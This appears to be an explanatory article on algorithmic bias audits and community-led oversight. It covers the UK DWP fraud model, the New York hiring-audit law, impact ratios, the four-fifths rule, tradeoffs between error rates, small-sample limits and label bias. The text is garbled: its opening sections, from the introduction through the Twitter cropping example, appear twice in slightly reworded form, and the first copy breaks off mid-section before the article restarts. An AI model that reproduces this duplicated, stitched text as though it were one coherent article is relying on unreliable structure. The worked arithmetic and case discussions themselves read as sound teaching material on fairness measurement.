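# Algorithmic audits and community-led oversight: which harms each finds

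## What algorithmic audits and community-led oversight are

Governments, hospitals and employers use algorithms to help decide whom to investigate, whom to treat and whom to interview. They check these systems with compliance checklists, impact assessments written before a system goes live, and bias audits, which compare results or errors between demographic groups. Critics argue that these checks miss harms that the people subject to the systems can detect, and that those people should therefore share in the oversight. The critics are making one claim about knowledge (who can find which harms) and another about power (who should decide what happens next), and either could be true without the other.

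In *Queering the Audits* (2026), Pranav, Valentine and colleagues write that standard technical audits cannot detect harms that show only in a community's lived experience. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of auditing tools designed with educators in Hawaiʻi, makes the weaker claim that in many cases users find problems that expert auditors overlooked. The evidence in *Queering the Audits* comes from sixteen queer attendees of a conference workshop, who spent half an hour listing the harms of four types of system, including a mental health chatbot for queer youth and a model that removes sexually explicit images from social media. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that their method finds what a technical audit misses, because nobody ran one on the same systems. They offer the work as a proof of concept.

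The dispute matters for systems already in use. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to score requests for Universal Credit advances for fraud risk. These advances are early payments to people who have just claimed the country's main working-age benefit. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the model profiles around a million people a year. An internal analysis from February 2024, which campaigners obtained through a freedom of information request, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A second analysis in 2025 also found disparities, and the DWP decided to keep the model running. It is unclear whether claimants would have found anything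 that the department's analysts did not, and whether it would have changed that decision.

### Kinds of audit and what is not an audit

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an algorithmic system against stated questions or standards, carried out by the system's owner or an outsider. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that the word "audit" has come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, propose a narrower definition that requires a named target, stated expectations, an assessor separate from the team that built the system, and the aim of holding someone to account.

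*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. In an internal (first-party) audit, a company's own staff test its product. In a commissioned (second-party) audit, the company hires a contractor to test it. Independent (third-party) auditors have no contract with the company; they may be researchers, journalists, regulators, campaign groups or the people affected. A contract tends to give the auditor access to data and the model, but it also gives them a reason to please the company. Independent auditors don't have that incentive, but they can often only send the system queries and record its outputs. Birhane and colleagues add that companies may retaliate against independent auditors once they publish.

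Authors use these labels differently, which can mislead readers. Birhane and colleagues count every contracted auditor as internal, including the "independent auditors" whom large platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes an older convention in which "third party" means someone engaged specifically to do the audit, so journalists, academics and non-profits who investigate a system uninvited don't count as auditors. When a company announces an independent audit, it helps to know who chose and paid the auditor.

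An impact assessment is a document, usually written before deployment, that sets out a system's likely effects and the planned safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 proposal by Reisman and colleagues, who modelled it on environmental assessment. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people, often writes the assessment. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) contrasts impact assessments with external audits, which require access to the system and must end in a verdict others can act on, such as pass or fail. Even a sincere impact assessment may contain no measurements of the working system.

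Someone using a compliance checklist confirms that the system or its paperwork meets each listed requirement. *Impact Matters!* (2026) describes legally focused audits as concerned with potential harms that also violate applicable law, so a system can meet every requirement and still cause a lawful harm. A legal duty to audit also does not guarantee a common method. Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined reports of audits under the Digital Services Act and found large differences in methodology and technical depth.

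The other side of the dispute involves two practices that writers often treat as one. In a user audit, ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in a system, alone or with tools made for the purpose. In a community-led audit, an affected group or its organisations set the questions, usually with technical help. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes nine steps, from choosing a system to making recommendations. Community members help choose the system, explain how it behaves day to day, and recruit people outsiders could not reach. The auditors work out what data they can lawfully get and which tests that data can support. How much the community does depends on the method. Members can design experiments, act as test users, or donate records of their own use, but they mostly advise and watch when the auditors read source code or scrape a website.

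Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also point out that users and affected groups may be different people. For example, human resources officers use software that screens CVs, but the applicants it ranks low never use it. A user audit staffed by those officers would leave these applicants out.

### The history of audit studies

Early audit studies already included the participation that critics now ask for. Vecchione and colleagues trace the audit study to the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations worked with researchers to measure racial discrimination. In a "community self-survey", residents organised the study and did the interviewing themselves, after training from researchers. Civil rights were not yet protected by statute, so the organisers relied mostly on information and persuasion, and some met with the organisations they had tested to discuss the results. According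 to a 1951 manual defending the method, people trust knowledge more, and act on it more readily, when they have gathered it themselves.

In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large tests in which people posed as tenants and buyers. Community groups and local researchers ran the tests, which showed discrimination against Black home-seekers across the country and influenced federal policy.

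Researchers then stopped working with communities, because the partnerships took a lot of time and did little for academic careers. Critics could also always say that two human testers differed in something other than race, so researchers turned to fictitious applications on paper. In the best-known of these studies, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each and found that employers called back Black applicants much less often than otherwise equal white ones. This method let a handful of researchers run a large, tightly controlled test without help from anyone subject to the discrimination.

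The newer audit designs were more rigorous but narrower in scope. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 hiring studies, only 13 of which followed candidates as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination took place after the callback. Many of the newer designs also measure discrimination across a whole market without identifying any discriminating employer, so an affected group has nobody to confront. Auditors of algorithms often avoid this last problem because they usually examine one identifiable system.

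### How much power participation gives

"Participation" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to holding a veto. Writers on AI still use the scale that Arnstein (1969) devised for American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. She defined participation as the redistribution of power to people who lack it, and ranked arrangements on eight rungs by how much power they hand over. She did not count the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation, because officials use meetings to win people's support or to "cure" them. The other six correspond roughly to the forms that oversight of algorithms takes.

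| Form of participation | Arnstein's rung | What the affected group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Informing | Learn that the system exists and what it is for |
| Being consulted | Consultation | Answer surveys and speak at hearings, with no assurance of any effect |
| Advising | Placation | Sit on an advisory body, a standing panel that officials must or may consult but that cannot block a decision |
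| Co-running an audit | Partnership | Negotiate the questions, the methods and the use of the results |
| Controlling the decision | Delegated power; citizen control | Approve, change or stop the system |

Arnstein calls informing, consultation and placation "tokenism" when officials offer nothing beyond them. These categories fit audits imperfectly because power over an audit differs from power over the system. A group may control every question in an independent audit even though the deployer does not have to respond to the group.

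The ladder also ranks power but does not rank knowledge, as two of Arnstein's own cases show. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the programme switched to setting up credit institutions. Consultation was enough to catch the mistake. In Providence, Rhode Island, Black residents noticed that a plan for six playgrounds put four in the white district and two in theirs, though the neighbourhood was half Black and half white. An official replied with a long technical account of land costs, and the meeting endorsed the plan. The residents had found the disparity without an expert, but they lacked the means to contest the official's answer.

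Arnstein acknowledged that the scheme had limits, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

Most surveys place current practice low on the ladder. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, report that Corbett and colleagues applied the ladder to recent research on participatory AI and found that most projects inform or consult participants. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) cites a review by Delgado and colleagues of 80 projects, of which ten involved stakeholders in setting the system's scope and purpose and three involved them throughout. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, counts 39 community-led projects and six public consultations among 131 documented projects, but included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. This criterion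 excludes much of what the other reviews counted, and Mushkani warns against reading the figures as prevalence. Even this collection has only six participatory audits.

### Three ways an audit can miss a harm

"The audit missed it" covers three different failures.

The harm may be one that the audit did not measure. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the second fairness analysis of the benefit model, measured only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. Analysts could not measure the other eight because too few of the claimants the model flagged had answered the department's optional equality questions. The analysis therefore could not have shown whether the model flags Black claimants more often without good reason.

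An audit may also miss a harm that its questions cover. Vecchione and colleagues recount that Twitter had already audited its system internally for bias when a student posted pictures on the site of himself or others with a Black colleague, and the automatic cropping kept showing only the white faces.

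## What algorithmic audits and community-led oversight are

Governments, hospitals and employers use algorithms to help decide whom to investigate, treat or interview. They check these systems with bias audits, which compare results or errors between demographic groups, with impact assessments written before a system goes live, and with compliance checklists. Critics argue that these checks miss harms that the people subject to the systems can detect, and that those people should therefore share in the oversight. The first claim is about who can find which harms and the second is about who should decide what happens next, so either could be true without the other.

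Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) write in *Queering the Audits* that standard technical audits cannot detect harms that show only in a community's lived experience. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of auditing tools designed with educators in Hawaiʻi, makes the weaker claim that users often find problems that expert auditors overlooked. The evidence in *Queering the Audits* comes from sixteen queer attendees of a conference workshop, who spent half an hour listing the harms of four types of system, including a mental health chatbot for queer youth and a model that removes sexually explicit images from social media. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that, because nobody ran a technical audit of the same systems, they cannot show that their method finds what such an audit misses. They offer the work as a proof of concept.

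The dispute matters for systems already in use. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to score the fraud risk of requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the country's main working-age benefit. According to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the model profiles around a million people a year. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024, which campaigners obtained through a freedom of information request, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Another analysis in 2025 also found disparities, and the department decided to keep the model running. Would claimants have found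 anything that the department's analysts did not, and would it have changed that decision?

### Kinds of audit, and what is not an audit

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an algorithmic system, by its owner or an outsider, against stated questions or standards. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that people now use the word for almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, want to reserve it for work that has a named target, stated expectations, an assessor separate from the team that built the system, and the aim of holding someone to account.

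*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. In an internal (first-party) audit, a company's own staff test its product. In a commissioned (second-party) audit, a paid contractor tests it. Independent (third-party) auditors have no contract with the company; they may be researchers, journalists, regulators, campaign groups or the affected people themselves. Contracted auditors tend to get access to data and the model, but they have an incentive to please the client. Independent auditors don't have that incentive, but often they can only send the system queries and record its outputs. Birhane and colleagues add that independent auditors are exposed to corporate retaliation once they publish.

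Authors define these labels differently, which can mislead readers. Birhane and colleagues count every contracted auditor as internal, including the "independent auditors" whom large platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes a convention in which "third party" means someone brought in specifically to do the audit, so journalists, academics and non-profits who investigate a system uninvited don't count as auditors at all. When a company announces an independent audit, it helps to find out who chose and paid the auditor.

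An impact assessment is a document, usually written before deployment, that sets out a system's likely effects and the planned safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 proposal by Reisman and colleagues, who modelled it on environmental assessment. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system on people, often writes the assessment, and even a sincere one can lack any measurement of the working system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) contrasts impact assessments with external audits, which need access to the system and must end in a verdict that others can act on, such as pass or fail.

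Someone using a compliance checklist confirms that the system or its paperwork meets each listed requirement. *Impact Matters!* (2026) describes legally focused audits as concerned with potential harms that also violate applicable law, so a system can pass every check and still cause lawful harm. A legal duty to audit also doesn't guarantee a common method. Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined reports of audits under the Digital Services Act and found large differences in methodology and technical depth.

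The other side of the dispute includes two practices that are easily confused. In a user audit, ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in a system, with or without tools made for the purpose. In a community-led audit, an affected group or its organisations set the questions, usually with technical help. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes nine steps, from choosing a system to making recommendations. Community members help choose the system, explain how it behaves day to day, and recruit people whom an outsider could not reach. The auditors work out what data they can lawfully get and which tests it can support. How much the community does depends on the method. Members can design experiments, act as test users, or donate records of their own use, but when the auditors read source code or scrape a website, members mostly advise and watch.

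Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also point out that users and affected groups may be different people. Human resources officers use software that screens CVs, but the applicants it ranks low never touch it, so a user audit staffed by human resources officers would leave those applicants out.

### The history of audit studies

Early audit studies already had the participation that critics now ask for. Vecchione and colleagues trace the audit study to the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations worked with researchers to measure racial discrimination. In a "community self-survey", residents organised the study and did the interviews themselves, after training from researchers. Civil rights were not yet protected by statute, so the organisers relied mainly on information and persuasion, and some discussed the results with the organisations they had tested. A 1951 manual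 defended the method on the grounds that people find knowledge more authentic, and are more likely to act on it, when they have gathered it themselves.

In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large tests in which people posed as prospective tenants and buyers. Community groups and local researchers helped run the tests, which showed discrimination against Black home-seekers across the country and influenced federal policy.

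Over time, communities stopped taking part in the work. Partnerships took a lot of effort and did little for academic careers, and critics could always say that two human testers differed in something other than race. So researchers turned to fictitious applications on paper. In one well-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, and found that employers called back Black applicants much less often than otherwise equal white ones. With this method, a few researchers could run a large, tightly controlled test without help from anyone subject to the discrimination.

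The studies became more rigorous but also narrower. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 hiring studies. Only 13 of them followed candidates as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination took place after the callback. Many of the newer designs also measure discrimination across a whole market without identifying any employer who discriminates, so an affected group has nobody to confront. Auditors of algorithms often avoid this problem because they tend to examine one identifiable system.

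### How much power participation gives

"Participation" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to holding a veto. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defines it as the redistribution of power to people who lack it, and ranks arrangements on eight rungs by how much power they hand over. Arnstein devised the ladder for American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, and writers on AI still use it. The two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, do not count as participation, because officials use meetings to win people's support or to "cure" them. The other six correspond roughly to the forms that oversight of algorithms takes.

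| Form of participation | Arnstein's rung | What the affected group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Informing | Learn that the system exists and what it is for |
| Being consulted | Consultation | Answer surveys and speak at hearings, with no assurance of any effect |
| Advising | Placation | Sit on an advisory body, a standing panel that officials must or may consult but that cannot block a decision |
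| Co-running an audit | Partnership | Negotiate the questions, the methods and the use of the results |
| Controlling the decision | Delegated power; citizen control | Approve, change or stop the system |

Arnstein calls informing, consultation and placation "tokenism" when officials offer nothing beyond them. This idea does not fully fit audits, because power over an audit differs from power over the system. A group may control every question in an independent audit while the deployer has no obligation to reply to it.

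The ladder also ranks power but not knowledge, as two of Arnstein's own cases show. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. After the residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, the programme switched to setting up credit institutions. Consultation was enough to catch the mistake. In Providence, Rhode Island, Black residents noticed that a plan for six playgrounds put four in the white district and two in theirs, though the neighbourhood was half Black and half white. An official replied with a long technical account of land costs, and the meeting endorsed the plan. The residents had found the disparity without an expert, but they lacked the means to contest the official's answer.

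Arnstein acknowledged that the scheme has limits, because real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

Reviewers mostly place current practice low on the ladder. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, report that Corbett and colleagues applied the ladder to recent research on participatory AI and found that most of the work informs or consults participants. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) cites a review by Delgado and colleagues of 80 projects, ten of which involved stakeholders in setting the system's scope and purpose and three of which involved them throughout the design. Of the 131 projects documented in Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026), 39 were community-led and only six were public consultations, but Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants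 to influence decisions, which excludes many consultations. Mushkani also warns against reading the figures as prevalence. Even in this collection, only six projects were participatory audits.

### Three ways an audit can miss a harm

"The audit missed it" covers three different failures.

An audit may miss a harm because it doesn't test for it. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the later fairness analysis of the benefit model, measured only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. Analysts could not measure the other eight because too few of the claimants whom the model flagged had answered the department's optional equality questions. The analysis therefore could not have shown whether the model flags Black claimants more often without good reason.

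An audit can also miss a harm that its questions cover. Vecchione and colleagues describe how a student posted pictures on Twitter and the site's automatic cropping kept showing only the white faces in the previews. Other users tried their own pictures and got similar results. Twitter had already run an internal bias audit on the system. After these tests, it announced that it would revisit the cropping and give users more control over previews.

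The people in charge may also see the harm and judge it acceptable. The DWP found that the model flagged some age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44 and that those flags were less often right, so these groups had more false positives (people flagged wrongly). The department pointed to human review of every flagged request, a median delay of one day, and a model about three times as effective as random selection at finding risk. It concluded that continued use was "reasonable and proportionate" and promised to retrain the model. That judgement may be fair, but the one-day figure covers only flagged requests that staff later approved, so it leaves out any honest claimants they refused.

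Affected people can raise questions that an audit left out, and a crowd of users trying many inputs can find a fault that a small team's test cases did not cover. More detection adds little when an authority has already seen a harm and accepted it, because the disagreement is over whose judgement should count. Community methods also have gaps. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) notes that many of them consult people while a system is being designed but do not keep checking it once it is in use.

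### Noticing, confirming and remedying

People notice a harm when they suspect, from experience or from a test, that a system is treating someone badly. They confirm it when they have evidence good enough to rule out chance and innocent explanations. A remedy is a correction, payment, change or withdrawal that follows. Advocates on every side tend to present evidence of noticing, confirmation or remedy as evidence of one of the others.

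People can notice an apparent harm that an investigation then fails to confirm. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they had access to the same assets. Others reported the same pattern, newspapers covered the story, and New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple of wrongdoing.

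A test can confirm a harm without leading to a lasting remedy. The Home Office commissioned an independent laboratory test of the face recognition software that British police use to search their national database. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the test had found the software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. They raised the confidence threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change the next month after forces complained of fewer investigative leads.

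Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. They found many tools for evaluating systems but far fewer for discovering harms (45 of the 390), communicating results or pressing for change. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and concluded that only some audits lead to consequences such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule.

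The DWP model has gone through much of this process. The department's figures for 2024–25 show that the model flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, but staff were no more likely to refuse flagged requests from foreign nationals. The IMA, a British watchdog for citizens' rights, also learned of concerns about nationality from stakeholders and independent research. It raised these concerns with the department and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action, as its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records.

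## How a bias audit measures discrimination and what its numbers leave out

Reporting only how often the DWP's model flags foreign nationals, or only how often staff refuse the flagged requests, would misrepresent the model. Every bias auditor has to choose between measurements like these, after making several other choices that affect the result.

### Choosing the decision, the groups and the data

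The auditor first chooses a decision to examine. Hiring may involve several, such as software ranking the CVs, a recruiter drawing up a shortlist and a manager interviewing. Suppose the software passes women at 90% of the men's rate and the interviewers pass them at 85% of the men's rate. Each stage looks tolerable, but women get through both at only about 77% of the men's rate. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues studied 116 bias audits published under New York City's law on hiring software. They point out that audits of a single tool are incomplete because applicants also face other tools and human decision-makers.

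New York requires figures by race, by sex and by the two combined. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only those groups, so these audits did not measure discrimination by age, pregnancy or disability.

The auditor also needs data, and the obvious source is records of real decisions. One employer may have too few, so New York lets auditors pool records from several employers who use the same tool. But employers set different pass marks, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the pooled data came from the employer who had posted the audit. Where real records are too scarce, auditors may use test data. In some cases they produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which gives every group roughly equal scores however the tool treats real applicants.

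### The impact ratio

The usual measure in hiring is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.

| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 |

Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence that a procedure disadvantages a group. This employer would have reached 0.80 by selecting 160 women, ten more than it did.

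In 54% of the New York audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors had interpreted the comparison group in different ways, and this can change the result. If an auditor divided the women's rate in the example by the rate for all applicants (550 of 1,500), the ratio would be 0.82 and the employer would pass.

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to set the pass mark. For these tools, New York's auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors report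 disparities across the whole range of scores.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a fraud model flags 2% of one group and 10% of another. An auditor who compares the shares of people who were not flagged gets 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, which passes comfortably. Yet members of the second group are five times as likely to face an investigation.

The four-fifths threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the version published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a ratio above 0.80 can still count against an employer if the gap is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.80 may not count if it rests on small numbers. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study of the New York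 audits, describes the rule as a convention that gives employers and developers strong reasons to aim for a ratio above 0.80, since such a ratio attracts less scrutiny.

A low ratio is not enough to prove discrimination in court. The worker must also show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have reduced the disparity.

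The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had concluded they violate the Constitution. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that nearly every job qualification affects some group more than another, so liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, which adds that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to them from its own hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM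 Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

### Four ways to count flags and errors

A selection rate doesn't show whether the selections were right. To check that, an auditor needs to know the correct answer in each case. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes four measures that an auditor can compute from a table of right and wrong flags. The invented table below covers 1,000 younger and 1,000 older claimants at a benefits office that uses a model to choose claims for investigation.

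| | Younger claimants | Older claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claim has an error, model flags it | 160 | 80 |
| Claim has an error, model doesn't flag it | 40 | 20 |
| Claim is correct, model flags it (false positive) | 80 | 90 |
| Claim is correct, model doesn't flag it | 720 | 810 |

The four measures mostly differ in what they divide by.

| Measure | Calculation | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
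| Selection rate | All flagged ÷ whole group | 24% | 17% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone with a correct claim | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 33% | 53% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 8% | 9% |

The model has the same false positive rate at every age, because anyone who files a correct claim has a one in ten chance of being flagged. Younger people can still correctly object that the office investigates them more often, and older people can correctly object that more than half of the investigations of them find nothing.

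No adjustment can make all four measures equal here. The share of a group wrongly flagged is its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with correct claims. That proportion is 80% among younger claimants and 90% among older ones, so equal false positive rates of 10% produce unequal shares of 8% and 9%. The shares can be equal only if the rates differ or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

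The office could instead equalise the other three measures. Suppose it flags 150 people in each group and half of those flags are wrong. Both groups then have a selection rate of 15%, a false discovery rate of 50%, and a share wrongly flagged of 7.5%. But the false positive rate is 9.4% for younger claimants and 8.3% for older ones. The office also catches 75 of the 100 errors among older claimants but only 75 of the 200 among younger ones. The difference in false positive rates is small because most claims in both groups are correct, and it would grow if the true error rates were further apart.

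A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, although complete equality on every measure is mathematically impossible. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it compares reducing bias to a game of whack-a-mole, in which lowering bias by one definition always raises it by another.

Someone therefore has to decide which inequality is worst, and the answer depends on what happens to the people the model flags or misses. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) work through this choice for hospitals. A model that predicts readmission decides who gets extra support after discharge. A false positive wastes a nurse's visit, while a missed patient goes home without help, so they would compare the rate of missed cases between groups. They choose the same measure for sepsis alarms, with the alarm rate held fixed, because delayed treatment can kill. In fraud detection, a wrong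 flag harms the claimant more directly than a missed case of fraud does, and Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged.

Practical limits also affect which error rate an audit uses. A benefits office can calculate its false discovery rate from investigations it has already done. To calculate the false positive rate, it also needs to know how many unflagged claims were correct, which means checking a sample of people the model did not flag.

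### Small groups and missing records

Suppose an employer's tool selects 6 of 20 women (30%) and 40% of a very large number of men. The impact ratio is 0.75, as in the first example. But the 95% interval for the women's rate, a range calculated to contain the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100, runs from about 10% to 50%. The tool might be selecting women at a quarter of the men's rate, or it might favour them. With 500 women and the same 30% selection rate, the interval is 26% to 34%, which excludes the men's rate of 40%.

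An auditor with data on only 20 women would usually miss the disparity even if it were real. At the conventional 5% significance level, the test would show that women do worse than men only if the tool selected three or fewer of the 20. If the tool's true selection rate for women is 30%, this happens about 11% of the time. The auditor would need data on about 180 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

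Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a tool selects 40% of applicants overall and rejects all five members of a group, the chance of that happening without bias is still about 8%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a method for calculating how bad the results for a group of a given size must be before a test can show bias.

The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size, so it can err in both directions. An employer that selects 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women fails the rule, though selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer that selects 40,000 of 100,000 men and 33,000 of 100,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.825, although chance could hardly explain the difference.

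Measures of error need still larger groups because they use only some of each group's members. Roy and colleagues note that the rate of missed cases depends on the number of people who actually have the condition. If 10% of a group of 200 patients develop sepsis, the auditor has 20 cases from which to calculate that rate.

An experiment by Roy and colleagues shows how strongly group size affects what an audit finds. They created synthetic patient records for 16 diseases and compared error rates across 15 characteristics, such as income and insurance. The number of diseases in which a characteristic produced a statistically significant gap was only moderately correlated with the size of the gap (0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the audit could have detected for that characteristic. They conclude that when an audit finds no disparity, there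 may be none, the auditor may have tested the wrong features, or the group may have been too small, and that the printed result looks the same in each case. Because the records were synthetic, the experiment is evidence about the method, not about real hospitals.

An audit that tests race and sex separately can miss bias against groups defined by both. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a tool selects 30 Black men, 50 Black women, 50 white men and 30 white women. Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants all have a selection rate of 40%, so the audit finds no disparity, even though Black men and white women are selected at 60% of the rate of Black women and white men. Testing every combination can reveal such gaps, but it often leaves few people in each group. Two sexes, seven racial categories, five age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability make 140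 groups. If 1,500 people apply, the average group has about 11 members. If the auditor tests all 140 groups at the 5% level, about seven will appear to show bias by chance, even if the tool has none.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes avoiding these false alarms by counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. In the first hiring example, the gap is ten percentage points, with an interval of about five to fifteen, so the score is five. With only 20 women, the interval includes zero, so the score is zero. This stops developers from altering a model to fix a disparity that may not exist. But a small group that the model does harm can also score zero, so a score of zero does not rule out harm.

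New York lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* found that the published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. A percentage is an odd cut-off, because precision depends mainly on the number of people. In a pooled set of a million applicants, a group just under the limit would have nearly 20,000 members, more than enough for a test.

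Race or sex was missing for at least some applicants in 83% of the New York audits. Suppose the first example had 200 applicants of unknown sex in addition to its 1,000 men and 500 women. If all 200 were women the tool had rejected, the women's selection rate would be 150/700, or 21%. If all 200 were women it had selected, the rate would be 350/700, or 50%. The impact ratio could therefore be anything from 0.54 to 1.25. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

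Disability combines all of these problems. The federal guidelines ask employers to keep records by sex and race, but do not cover disability or age. Many applicants would rather not disclose a disability to an employer. Even complete records would be hard to use, because a video interview scored by software presents different obstacles to someone who is deaf, someone who stammers and someone who is blind. If the auditor puts them in one category, the average can hide a severe obstacle for one of them, but separating them makes the groups tiny. However, an auditor may not need a statistical test to find this kind of harm. If a deaf applicant cannot answer because the interview has no captions, one attempt is enough to show the fault.

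### What comparisons between groups do not contain

Every measure of error depends on a record of the right answer, which developers call the label. If the labels are biased, the audit can miss the bias completely. Suppose 1,000 citizens and 1,000 immigrants claim a benefit, and 100 claims in each group are mistaken. Past caseworkers recorded all of those mistakes, but also recorded 50 correct claims by immigrants as mistaken. A model that learned these records perfectly would flag 100 citizens and 150 immigrants. An auditor who checked it against the records would find no false positives in either group, although a third of the flagged immigrants had made correct claims. The selection rates would differ, at 10% and 15%, but the office could cite its own records as proof that immigrants make more mistakes.

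Lighthouse Reports raises this possibility about Amsterdam, where the city trained its model on past investigations and admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Labels can also accurately record something other than what the model is meant to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, found that a widely used health algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients because it used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. The algorithm's overall accuracy figures did not reveal the problem.

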